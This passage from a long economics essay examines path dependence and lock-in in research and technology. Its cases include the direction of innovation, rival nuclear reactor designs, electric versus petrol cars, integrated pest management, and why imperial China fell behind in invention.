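Puffert thinks the case appears to meet the test for remediable inefficiency, but he does not say that it does. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules in, for example, 1925, and without that figure nobody can be sure that reform would have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis could also answer that regulation, not a free market, kept the wagons in use. That is a fair defence of their claim about private markets, but it makes the claim much narrower, since many large technical systems depend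 on rules about ownership and compensation.

### Large losses without a halt

Forgoing a 56% saving was a large loss. If productivity in coal haulage had been growing by 2% a year, the same fall in costs would have taken about 41 years. But the railways could make this saving only once. Scott's estimates do not show that costs had stopped falling, or that they would have kept falling faster with larger wagons. The closest thing to evidence of slower progress comes from the mines. *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies* (Scott, 2006) found that divided ownership of mineral rights kept British mines from concentrating their workings, which delayed mechanised haulage. Since this machinery already existed, the delay does not show that invention had stopped.

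The other three cases give even less support to a theory of stagnation. Computers replaced typewriters while keeping the same keyboard layout, DVDs replaced both kinds of cassette, and trains became much faster on Stephenson's gauge.

The cases differ most in who could collect the gain from a change. The makers of VHS could, and so could a North American railway company that owned both sides of a break in gauge. British railways could not until they and the collieries had the same owner. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is thus a good guide to when markets will correct themselves, but it is less reassuring where the gains are split among many owners. It also doesn't establish how common remediable losses are. Proving such a loss requires estimates of what the reform would have cost and what it would have saved, and nobody has supplied both, even for the coal wagons.

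## Why does research crowd into the leading approach?

Britain's coal merchants could have bought larger wagons in the 1920s because engineers had already designed them. A neglected line of research is harder to recover because its improvements have yet to be developed. If most researchers work on the approach already in use, its rivals fall further behind every year, and the whole field may advance more slowly than it could. Researchers' choices can therefore affect the rate of growth, whereas the typists and railways in the earlier cases mostly suffered a fixed loss.

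A field's research diversity depends on how many distinct approaches it pursues, how evenly it spreads its effort over them and how different they are. Several economists have built models in which sensible researchers each choose the most rewarding work, and the field puts too little effort into alternatives to the leading approach.

### Improvements that come too early

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) opens with the example of cars. Until the 2000s, almost all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, although people widely expected a large market for alternatives eventually. An engineer who improves a petrol car can sell the improvement at once, but one who improves an electric car must wait for demand to shift, and by then someone else has probably made something better. Later engineers may build on the early work, but patent law does not usually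 make them pay for it if their own improvement is large enough, and patents expire after twenty years.

Acemoglu first shows this with a single scientist who divides one period's work between a technology on sale now and one that may replace it in the next period. The more certain it is that others will improve on the scientist's work, the more time the scientist gives to the current technology, and in the limit all of it. A planner who cared about total output would instead shift time towards the future technology, because later improvements need something to build on.

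The figures in this example are illustrative, not Acemoglu's. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that demand shifts to electric cars and a 20% chance that a rival overtakes an inventor's improvement. The inventor also discounts future income by 5% a year, which has the same effect as a 5% yearly chance of losing it. These rates add up to 35%, and only the 10% leads to a payoff, so the inventor values the improvement at 0.10/0.35, or 29%, of what it would be worth if the demand already existed.

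For society, the improvement keeps its value when a rival overtakes it, because the rival's version builds on it. Only the wait matters, so society values the improvement at 0.10/0.15, or 67%. This second formula comes from a simpler model in Kortum (2012), *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*. The gap between the two values is widest in fields that move fast:

| Yearly chance that a rival overtakes the improvement | Inventor's value | Society's value |
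|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 50% | 15% | 67% |

At 20%, the inventor would work on electric cars only if the same effort produced at least 3.5 times as many improvements as it would in petrol cars. Society would gain from the switch if it produced more than 1.5 times as many.

Neglecting the alternative slows growth because the economy falls back whenever demand shifts to a less developed product. Suppose each product has a 20% chance per year of an advance that makes it 25% better, which adds 5 points to annual growth. If a tenth of products switch to their alternative every year, and the alternative is one advance behind and so 20% worse, the economy loses 2 points and grows at 3%.

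In Acemoglu's full model, moving some researchers to the alternatives can reduce growth. With the figures above, and with research on the alternatives 25% more productive, moving a tenth of the researchers would reduce long-run growth from 3% to about 2.7%. This happens because he assumes an alternative can fall only a set distance behind. After that, each advance in the current technology also advances the alternative, so early work on it often duplicates progress that would have come anyway. A small move of researchers raises long-run growth only if demand for a product shifts more often than researchers improve it. Acemoglu's own example probably doesn't meet this condition, since petrol cars went through a century of improvements before many buyers turned to electric ones.

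Kortum leaves out the automatic catching up and makes a stronger case for the alternative. He also assumes that only other researchers on the alternative can overtake an advance there, so the first few to try it face little competition. If research on the alternative is twice as productive and the other figures stay the same, one researcher in eight works on it. A planner would put every researcher on the alternative to be ready when demand shifts. In this version, the market has too little research on the alternative but more diversity than the planner wants.

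Acemoglu himself warns against judging by hindsight. Even if more varied research would have turned out better in several cases, that does not show it was the better choice given what people knew at the time.

### Races to the quick result

Inventors in these models neglect future gains because others will collect them. Competition can also distort inventors' choices even when they earn the full value of their inventions. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy, lower-value projects and also favour difficult projects where they can keep more of the social value.

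Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the race with a pandemic in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug treatment is worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because each reduces the need for the other. Society therefore gets 13 if the vaccine comes first (10 + 3) and 11 if the drug does (6 + 5).

Suppose a firm working on the drug is twice as likely to succeed in any month as one working on the vaccine. A patient firm with no rivals would start with the vaccine, since it will collect the value of both inventions. With ten firms in the race, each has only a one-in-ten chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly about the first. It compares 10 for the vaccine with 2 × 6 = 12 for the drug, so it chooses the drug.

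Larger rewards make this worse because they attract more firms. With many firms at work, each has more reason to hurry, even though both inventions will arrive soon and society therefore has less reason to settle for the quick one.

Bryan and colleagues used the projects that firms began in the first half of 2020, before large government subsidies could affect the choice, to estimate the distortion. They calculated that if a planner had assigned firms to projects, 74% more would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the shortfall in vaccine work disappeared when they assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore contributed to the shortfall, but less than the fact that a vaccine's maker captures only part of its benefit.

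### Crowding into promising problems

Researchers can also crowd into a field simply because its problems are more valuable. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, consider two researchers and two problems. Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration, that the problems are worth 100 and 60. One researcher working alone on a problem solves it 40% of the time, while two working on the same problem solve it 50% of the time and are equally likely to get the credit. If both choose the more valuable problem, each can expect 25. Switching to the other problem would bring only 24, so both stay. Together they can expect to produce 50, but they could expect 64 if they split up.

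The second researcher adds only 10 to the expected value of work on the better problem but receives 25, 15 of which comes out of the first researcher's share. This crowding occurs because nobody owns the problem, and patents do not prevent it because they only give people rights over solutions.

Competition also leads researchers to tackle good problems too soon and move between fields too often. A good problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so a planner is in less of a hurry to solve it. A competing researcher can't count on that, because someone else may solve it first. In one version of the model without movement between fields, a planner could raise the total value of research by up to about 20%. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses from timing and movement could be far larger, but they base this on rough calculations, not measurements of a real field.

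Even a researcher without rivals may stay with a familiar method for too long. The organisation theorist James March (1991) distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what already works. Exploitation usually produces results sooner and more reliably, so people who learn from their own experience tend to favour it.

For example, suppose an established method succeeds in half of all projects. An untried method has a one-in-four chance of having an 80% success rate; otherwise its rate is 20%. If three trials are enough to tell which, they yield on average 0.45 fewer successes than the established method would. Using the better method afterwards adds an average of 0.075 successes per project, so the gains make up for the loss only after nine projects, including the trials. A researcher who expects to run eight will sensibly keep to the established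 method. If a hundred such researchers shared their results, one set of trials would bring them about 60 extra successes, but each would prefer somebody else to run it.

### When researchers attract more researchers

None of this crowding has to be path dependent. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the value of the problems determines where researchers go, regardless of what happened earlier. Acemoglu also gives conditions under which the economy in his model has only one long-run outcome. A field can therefore progress too slowly without a historical accident or lock-in.

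In these models, each additional researcher makes a line of work less attractive to the next. Kortum suspects the opposite is often true. He thinks electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and that better batteries needed many talented people who could learn from one another. More competition might then attract researchers instead of driving them away. In his words, the problem would be "lack of a critical mass". He calls this speculative and offers no model of it.

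If he is right, researchers may face the same kind of lock-in as the buyers in Arthur's example, who all chose the technology that improved more slowly. The remedy would then be different too, because a funder who spread a budget thinly over ten alternatives might leave each too small to succeed.

Markets can also draw research toward the leading approach, because an improvement to a widely used technology has more customers. In models of clean energy built on this effect, firms keep improving fossil-fuel technology because it already dominates, which helps it stay dominant. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, finds that learning by doing strengthens this lock-in, because firms get more practice with the dominant technology.

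### When concentration is right

Concentrating research on one approach makes sense when that approach is clearly better than the others and likely to remain so. Spreading effort evenly would then mean paying people to work on inferior ideas.

Whether researchers should split up also depends on returns to scale. In the example of the two problems, splitting up was better because a second researcher on the same problem added little. Bryan and colleagues point out that if doubling the effort on a project at least doubles its chance of success, it is always best to work on one project at a time. A planner would put everyone on the best project and then move them all to the next. Some research is probably like this, for example when it needs one expensive machine or a minimum number of specialists.

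An advance in the leading technology may also reach more users. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two technologies that suit different industries. Two advances in one technology are worth a third more than one advance in each, because every industry can adopt the better technology. A planner would therefore assign more than half of the researchers to whichever technology is ahead, and in a market more than half choose it too. Usually too many choose it, because researchers consider their average chance of success and ignore how much their departure weakens the smaller group. But Gans finds no excess for some relationships between effort and success.

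A high share of researchers working on one approach is thus weak evidence of a problem. A critic would need to show that more work on that approach would now add little, and that the same work on another approach would add more.

### Subsidies for the laggard

In 2012, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous proposed temporary support for clean technology. If fossil fuels lead only because they had a head start, a government can subsidise clean research until the technology catches up, and firms will then continue the research without help. According to Donald, the policy works in models of this kind only if it is a "big push", because a subsidy too weak to cause a complete switch achieves almost nothing.

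Donald argues that this leaves out how much the developers of one technology borrow from others. Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries. The inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs used discoveries about silicon from earlier semiconductor research. When developers of a lagging technology can borrow from the leading one, they do not have to start from scratch, and can catch up without a big push.

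He used citations between American patents to estimate these spillovers, then calculated the best subsidies for clean transport. The subsidies would start at about 3.5 times the ordinary gap between the private and social returns to innovation if there were no spillovers. With spillovers and a carbon price that covers the damage from emissions, they would average about 0.4 times that gap over the first century. Patent citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom, but the model with spillovers fits the growth of clean technology in the 2010s. The model without them wrongly predicts that fossil fuels would have become more entrenched.

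An industry can escape lock-in and still change slowly. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 a ton combined with a subsidy equivalent to a 30% tax credit. In the simulation, clean transport technology took 83 years to move halfway to its new long-run position, and clean electricity took 97 years.

Choosing what to subsidise is difficult. Bryan and Lemus show that a policy to correct the direction of research has to depend on the value of inventions that firms could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes reward only what somebody has invented. According to an earlier abstract of their paper, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in 2017, these rewards may even do more harm than leaving the market alone. *Distorted Innovation* (2023) acknowledges that many government attempts at "picking winners" have failed.

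Some ways to support neglected research require less knowledge of this kind. Bryan and colleagues suggest promising in advance to buy a valuable invention at a price based on its expected value before the race begins, or letting competitors research it jointly. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that academic tenure already subsidises less profitable work. Acemoglu sees some hope in researchers, who differ in their skills and beliefs and do not all maximise profit. Universities can let them follow unpopular ideas that a company would tell them to drop. He considers this only a partial remedy. Too much disagreement could send half of all researchers to the alternative, which would not necessarily help growth.

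### Liability or restrictions in advance

A government may also want to redirect research because the leading technology could be harmful. Gans studies how to do this when nobody knows the harms beforehand, a question prompted by proposals to steer AI research. In his model, people discover harms mainly by using a technology.

Suppose that each advance in a technology adds 10 to its value to a user, and that using the technology turns out to cause a fixed harm of 15. After one advance, people should not use it, but after two it is worth 20 and does more good than harm. A ban on further research prevents the second advance and still lets people use the harmful version. A ban on use prevents that harm, but nobody will improve a technology that they cannot sell.

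A tax equal to the known harm discourages use for now and leaves inventors a reason to continue. But it doesn't account for harm the rival technology might cause, so too many users and researchers may move to the rival just because nobody has discovered its faults. Under liability, users and inventors pay for any harm that either technology causes, which gives them a reason to consider both. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, that the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and that a ban on research does worst.

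He also finds that if the harm is modest, putting even more research into the leading approach can be better insurance than spreading research more widely, because the approach's benefits can then grow to exceed the damage.

These results apply only to moderate harms that those responsible can largely pay for. Gans caps their liability at the value they got from the technology, so someone who gained 10 and caused 15 in damage would pay at most 10. If the harm were 30, even two advances would not make the technology worth using, and he accepts that the case for a ban would be stronger. He leaves open what to do when people cannot easily stop using a technology once its harms become clear. If researchers can detect harms in the laboratory, there is also a reason to look for them before anyone adopts the technology.

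## What happened to rival reactors, cars and pest controls?

Gans introduces his model with the petrol car and the light-water nuclear reactor, which proved hard to replace even after their drawbacks were known. Chemical pest control was also hard to replace. In each case, engineers and scientists concentrated on one approach for decades, so its rivals missed the improvements that research and practice might have brought.

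### Nuclear reactors

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons and a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but it absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. Heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's Candu, can run on natural uranium, but heavy water makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is expensive to separate. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors that used graphite as the moderator.

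More than ten reactor designs still seemed viable in the early 1950s, according to *Unlocking Clean Energy*, an energy policy essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) cites a summary of design studies from that decade, which gave the expected cost of electricity in mills (tenths of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour.

| Design | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Boiling water (a light-water type) | 6.4 mills |
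| Fast breeder (produces fuel as it runs) | 6.5 mills |
| Pressurised water (a light-water type) | 6.8 mills |
| Sodium-cooled with graphite moderator | 10.3 mills |

The engineer who compiled the figures, Theodore Stern, warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

In Cowan's account, the US Navy decided the matter in favour of light-water reactors. It wanted submarines that could stay underwater without needing air for a diesel engine. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear programme, shortlisted three reactor types, tested two and chose light water before all the relevant studies were complete. He later offered to build a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, partly so that he could continue work useful for a nuclear aircraft carrier if the government shelved the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which directed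 American nuclear research, wanted more research before building the station but lost the argument.

Public money increased this head start. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Commission's share of all federal research spending at about 20% just after the war and 10% by the early 1960s. On average, around 40% of the Commission's research budget went to power reactors. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study conservatively estimates that this limit was worth at least as much, up to 2005, as all the Commission's spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

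Westinghouse and General Electric learned to build light-water reactors on navy contracts. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, while the two firms had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. They then offered power companies fixed-price contracts and bore any unforeseen costs. In 1963 the projected cost of electricity from one of these plants, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, was 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American power companies ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

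These discounts are weak evidence of which reactor was better. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such discounting to help the better technology, but the navy had already paid for much of the two firms' learning, and no owner of a rival design had similar help.

The US government also promoted light-water reactors abroad. It wanted to demonstrate American technical leadership, limit the spread of weapons material and keep the Soviet Union from winning over non-aligned countries with cheap nuclear power. Its subsidies covered only reactor types tested in the United States. France had hoped Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would spread the French gas-graphite design. According to Cowan, Europe's willingness to drop that design reassured American buyers, and American orders in turn reassured Europeans.

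Learning from experience probably explains less of the light-water reactor's dominance than expectations do. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. On those figures, a government could have given a rival design most of the same advantage by paying for two plants. Buyers were relying on forecasts rather than results. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926. The makers' claims of great savings from larger plants proved far from true.

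#### Were the rivals better?

Cowan considers light-water reactors inferior. On average, heavy-water reactors had better operating records up to 1987, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors became more reliable than other types in the mid-1980s. These averages do not account for differences in regulation. If each country counts equally, light water looks much better because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still ranks behind heavy water.

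Records outside Cowan's comparison weaken the case for the rival reactors. Britain began building its gas-cooled station at Dungeness B in 1965, but the station first supplied electricity in 1983. In 1997 Ontario Hydro, the main operator of Candu reactors, announced that it would take seven of them out of service after a review found serious failings in how it ran its plants. Those failings don't count against the Candu design, but good management could also have raised Cowan's averages, which don't separate the effects of management from those of design.

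The larger difficulty is Cowan's definition of the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit if it had survived. Nobody can observe how heavy-water reactors would have developed with the navy's money and 50 years of orders. Cowan has strong evidence that history decided the outcome, but only suggestive evidence that the outcome was worse. Light water was also among the cheapest options in the 1950s estimates, so choosing it was reasonable at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence at most.

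#### Did light water cause the nuclear slowdown?

American rules of the 1970s let a manufacturer build copies of an approved plant without repeating the whole approval process, which favoured the standard light-water models and made it harder to switch to other designs. According to Issues in Science and Technology, this lock-in kept safer and cheaper designs off the market. For example, newer designs can cool themselves without pumps after a fault, which might have prevented the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

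But the same essay lists other troubles, including construction delays, cost overruns, falling revenue in electricity markets and political opposition. Slower growth in demand also mattered. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973, fast enough to double every decade, and much more slowly afterwards. Power companies went on to cancel more than 100 planned reactors.

Nuclear construction also slowed in countries that chose other designs, which is rough evidence that light water did not cause the slowdown. Canada finished its last heavy-water reactor in 1993, and Britain stopped ordering gas-cooled ones. France, by contrast, dropped its own gas-graphite design and built a light-water fleet that supplies most of its electricity. The choice of reactor may have made nuclear power somewhat more expensive or less safe, but it does not explain why some countries kept building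 and others stopped.

Advanced designs are still rare in 2026. Russia has two sodium-cooled fast reactors supplying power at Beloyarsk, and China put a helium-cooled reactor into commercial operation at Shidao Bay in December 2023. In 2024, TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, began preparing a site in Wyoming for a sodium-cooled plant. Light-water reactors made up around 90% of nuclear capacity in the mid-2010s and are still being ordered. Even Ontario, the home of the heavy-water Candu reactor, approved construction of a small light-water reactor in 2025.

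### Cars

American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars in 1900. Fewer than a quarter ran on petrol, and the rest used steam or electricity. Steam cars were powerful but needed frequent stops for water. Electric cars were quiet and easy to start, but they had a short range and few places to charge outside cities. Early petrol cars were dirtier, noisier and more dangerous.

Steam cars had already lost most of the market to petrol before the outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that a popular account blames for their defeat. The outbreak began in 1914, when Ford alone was already making more than 200,000 petrol cars a year. To stop the disease spreading, authorities in New England removed the horse troughs where steam cars filled up, which may have hurt the remaining makers of steam cars.

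Business decisions are a more plausible cause of petrol cars' success over electric ones. Leading electric-car firms ran taxi services, while petrol-car firms sold to private owners, a market that could grow much larger. Petrol cars could also use existing networks for distributing oil products. Once they were ahead, mass production made them cheaper, and more drivers meant more filling stations and mechanics. Research then focused on the cars that sold most, for the reasons in Acemoglu's model.

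Electric cars also had a technical disadvantage that was not due to chance. A kilogram of petrol contains roughly 12,000 watt-hours of energy. Even if the engine wastes four-fifths of it, 2,400 reach the wheels. A kilogram of lead-acid battery holds about 30. Electric cars polluted city streets less, but they were worse for long journeys. Whether they would have improved much sooner with more support depends on how quickly battery chemists could have made progress, which sales figures from 1910 don't show.

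#### What car patents show

Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied the direction of this research in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They collected car patents from 80 countries and classed those for combustion engines as "dirty" and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean". Firms operate in different countries, so a rise in one country's fuel taxes affects some firms more than others. They used these differences to estimate how each firm's research responded to fuel prices.

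Firms facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm that already held many patents of one kind tended to file more of that kind, which for dirty patents meant engines. Firms also filed more clean patents where other inventors had done so.

This is good evidence of path dependence in research, but persistence alone does not show that firms were trapped. A company with a thousand engine specialists has a sensible reason to keep improving engines. The response to fuel prices also suggests firms could change direction when the rewards changed. And an industry can change faster than its older firms if newcomers enter. The Chinese company BYD, now one of the largest makers of electric cars, started in 1995 by making rechargeable batteries.

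#### How electric cars returned

The battery that revived the electric car came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and demand from camera, phone and laptop buyers funded years of early development that car buyers would not have paid for. Tesla's first production car, in 2008, used nearly 7,000 cells of a size common in laptops. Modern lithium-ion cells hold around 250 watt-hours per kilogram, about eight times as much as lead-acid.

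Without this kind of borrowing, the carbon price and tax credit that Donald simulated would redirect research toward clean technology in electricity generation but not in transport, where it was further behind. He finds that a lagging technology benefits similarly if ideas become harder to find as a technology matures, because the leading technology then improves more slowly.

Governments promoted electric cars with subsidies, emission rules and, in China, support for manufacturers. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025* reports sales of more than 17 million electric cars in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. That was over a fifth of new cars worldwide, compared with about 4% in 2020, and the agency expected the share to exceed a quarter in 2025. Most cars on the road still burn petrol or diesel, but people buying new cars in many countries are no longer locked in to those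 fuels.

### Pest control

Farmers began spraying synthetic insecticides such as DDT in the 1940s. The chemicals were cheap and at first worked extremely well, so many researchers turned to testing new ones and neglected the biology of pests and other ways to control them. In 1959 a group of Californian entomologists described an alternative, now called integrated pest management, in which farmers count the pests in a field and spray only when the likely damage justifies it, using chemicals that spare the insects that eat the pests.

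Cowan and Gunby's *Sprayed to Death* (1996) uses Arthur's theory to explain why chemical pest control still dominates despite many claims that integrated management is better. The main obstacle is that a grower who relies on predatory insects will lose many of them if the neighbours spray, because the chemicals drift and the insects wander into treated fields. Grogan and Goodhue (2011) modelled this with one organic field and one conventional field that share a pest and its predator over five seasons. The conventional grower can use a broad insecticide that kills the predator or a selective one that spares it, but the selective product has drawbacks such as a higher price. A grower who chooses the broad insecticide does not bear the loss of predators in the organic field.

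Suppose, with invented figures, that a farm earns 100 per hectare by spraying. With integrated pest management it earns 60 if all its neighbours spray, rising steadily to 120 if none do. Each farm would gain 20 if they all switched together, but a farm that switched alone would lose 40. Switching becomes profitable only after two-thirds of the neighbours have stopped spraying. The lock-in here is local, so one valley can depend on spraying while the next does not.

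No company had much reason to organise the change to integrated pest management. Wolff and Recke (2000) point out in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* that chemical firms promote products they can sell, while integrated management is closer to a public good and needs support from society.

#### How resistance broke the pattern

Spraying kills the most vulnerable pests and leaves the resistant ones to breed, so its returns eventually fall. If resistance reduces the profit from spraying by 8 per hectare each year in the example above, spraying earns 76 after three years, and a farm can gain by switching to integrated management once 27% of its neighbours have switched. After six years spraying earns 52, and the lock-in ends because a farm does better with integrated management even if every neighbour still sprays.

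Real farms may not stop relying on pesticides so smoothly. Growers often respond to resistance by spraying more, which kills more predators and so makes the alternative less effective too. In the lower Rio Grande valley of Texas, sprays against the boll weevil killed the natural enemies of the tobacco budworm, until then a minor cotton pest. By the late 1960s the budworm had become resistant to the main insecticides, and growers lost crops despite repeated spraying. Many then switched to quick-maturing cotton and sprayed much less. This sequence fits Cowan and Gunby's explanation well, since the growers changed their method only after the old one had failed.

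Better chemicals helped Arizona's cotton growers escape lock-in. Ellsworth (2009), in *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward*, reports that selective insecticides introduced in 1996 "changed everything" in whitefly control because they let growers make more use of other methods. By 2000, cotton, vegetable and melon growers had also agreed on how to manage the pest across their crops.

Whether integrated management is better depends on the crop, the pest and the neighbours. The clearest evidence that farmers were missing out on a gain comes from joint campaigns against particular pests. *Are Community-Based Approaches to Manage Herbicide Resistance Wisdom or Folly*, published in Choices, reports that the programmes to eradicate the boll weevil in the American South and the pink bollworm in California saved farmers money in the long run, but only after considerable time and investment. Eradication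 is a different goal from integrated management, but it requires similar cooperation. The savings show that farms can do better together than alone, so these cases come close to remediable inefficiency.

### Why reactors changed least

Chemical pest control lost some of its advantage as pests became resistant, and petrol cars lost some of theirs as lithium-ion batteries made electric cars better. In both cases people could also change in small steps. A driver can try an electric car for the price of one car, and a group of growers can test a new method for a season. But a power company that wants to try an unfamiliar reactor may have to commit billions of dollars and wait a decade for the result.

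Rival reactors have also lacked a separate market to mature in. The navy paid for early light-water reactors because it valued long underwater voyages more than cheap electricity, much as camera owners paid extra for a light battery. Few customers have had a similar reason to buy an expensive early version of another type of reactor, so governments have had to provide most of the money for trying one.

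## Did imperial China stagnate because it kept to one path?

Some historians use similar reasoning to explain why a whole country, not just one industry, stopped advancing. In the late eleventh century, China produced an estimated 150,000 tons of iron a year, five or six times as much per person as Europe. By the thirteenth century, it had a water-powered machine for spinning hemp that Lin (1995), in *The Needham Puzzle*, considers as advanced as anything in Europe until about 1700. China also invented printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass, but Britain industrialised first.

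Joseph Needham, a Cambridge scientist who spent decades documenting Chinese technology, asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it had lost that lead. Some answers to the Needham question resemble lock-in, because they trace the slowdown to China's early success in farming or government. Others explain it by coal, wages or political competition in Europe, without any lock-in.

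### When China fell behind

Kenneth Pomeranz, the historian who named the "Great Divergence" between Europe and Asia, argued in 2000 that the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around Shanghai, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, date the divergence to around 1700. They estimate that income per person in eleventh-century Britain was less than half that of the region around Kaifeng, the capital of the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127). The Delta was level with Italy in about 1400 and stayed ahead of Britain until the end of the seventeenth century. Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date for the divergence.

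Averages for the whole of China give an earlier date. Broadberry, Guan and Li, in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, find that China had fallen behind Italy by 1300, though its richest parts may still have matched the richest parts of Europe. Historians also disagree about whether living standards in imperial China were falling. The economic historian Debin Ma describes them as flat in On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*.

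Broadberry and Zhai separate the effect of better methods from that of population growth by estimating growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, land, capital and education. The table gives their estimates for China in per cent per year.

| Period | Income per person | Land per person | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
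| 980s–1120s (Northern Song) | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.13 |
| 1120s–1400s | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1400s–1620s (Ming) | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 1620s–1690s (Ming to Qing) | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| 1690s–1840s (Qing) | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.10 |

British productivity rose by 0.31% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, so the same inputs produced about 54% more by the end. In China, the same inputs produced about 14% less after 150 years of Qing decline.

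The productivity estimates for the Song and Ming are sensitive to how education is measured. Broadberry and Zhai measure it by the number of book titles, which multiplied under the Ming. If education had grown only as fast as the population, Ming productivity would have risen very slightly instead of falling. Their series of titles starts after the Northern Song, and they enter no growth in education for that period. If education had kept pace with population then, the Song gain would disappear. Under the same assumption, the Qing decline becomes a little steeper, so it is the most secure evidence of stagnation.

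### Elvin's high-level trap

The historian Mark Elvin proposed the best-known trap in 1973, and the economists Anthony Tang and Kang Chao later developed it. As Lin explains their argument, Chinese farmers could own land and sell their crops, so they had good reason to adopt better methods. Larger harvests fed more people, and families who wanted male heirs married their children early, so the population grew until little new land was left to farm.

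Labour then became cheap, while materials and equipment became expensive. Suppose a machine costs 100 coins and saves 200 days of work over its life. It saves the buyer 200 coins if workers earn one coin a day, but only 80, less than its price, if they earn 0.4 coins. Chinese farmers also consumed most of what they grew, which left little to invest, and there were few ways left to improve traditional methods. Elvin called this a high-level equilibrium trap because farming had reached a high standard before it stalled. European farming had developed more slowly under feudalism, so it still had room to improve and a need to save labour.

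Lin uses Chao's own figures to test whether crowding stopped people from inventing labour-saving tools. Of 68 major farm tools that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times, 35 date from 961–1279, about 11 per century, and only four from 1369–1644, fewer than two per century. But the population had halved between about 1100 and the 1390s, and cultivated land per person had risen from 5.5 to 8.7 mu (a mu is roughly a fifteenth of a hectare). If crowding had been the cause, people should have started inventing these tools again once it eased.

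Broadberry and Zhai's figures weaken this objection, because they show almost no change in land per person between the 1120s and the 1620s. But they don't support Elvin's account of the early slowdown, since steady land per person cannot easily explain why new tools became so rare. The trap fits the Qing period much better, because land per person fell by nearly half between the 1690s and the 1840s.

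Lin also doubts that labour was ever abundant enough to make machines pointless. A survey in the 1920s found that Chinese farmers had only about a month and a half a year without fieldwork. He doesn't think the country was too poor to invest, either. By one estimate, 31% of national output in 1933 was available for non-essentials. These are fair objections to a claim that the trap still held in the twentieth century, but the data are too late to show much about the fourteenth.

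### Experience, experiment and examinations

Lin himself argues that China ran short of new ideas, not demand for better technology. He treats invention as a series of trials, each of which might improve on the best existing method. Before modern science, most trials happened by chance as farmers and artisans worked. China had about twice Europe's population until about 1300, so it had more trials and an early lead.

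The returns to this kind of search fall quickly. If every trial is an independent draw from the same range of possibilities, the hundredth has a 1% chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. On average, the first 1,000 trials produce about 7.5 records, counting the first trial, and the next 1,000 produce only 0.7. China's burst of invention could therefore have faded without any change in its people or government.

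Experiments let one inventor run thousands of trials, but by themselves they only use up the possible improvements sooner. Scientific knowledge makes better improvements possible. If results follow a bell curve and science raises the average by one standard deviation, a success that used to take 1,000 trials takes about 55. Lin argues that Europe began to use science this way after the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century and that China did not.

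He blames the incentives created by the civil service examinations. Government office was the most honoured career in China, and after the Song dynasty officials owed their posts to the exams. Candidates had to memorise Confucian texts totalling 431,286 characters, which took about six years at 200 characters a day, and then study commentaries several times as long. Those who passed were occupied with official duties and winning promotion. Few gifted people had much reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods.

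This account can explain why exams and invention flourished together under the Song, since the farmers and artisans who made most inventions were not preparing for office. It fits the later timing less well. Lin accepts that historians still dispute how much science contributed to Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that science's importance is clear only by the mid-nineteenth century, well after China had fallen behind. Counts of famous scientists grow faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century, but Broadberry and Zhai warn that the two lists come from different authors and that only their trends can be compared.

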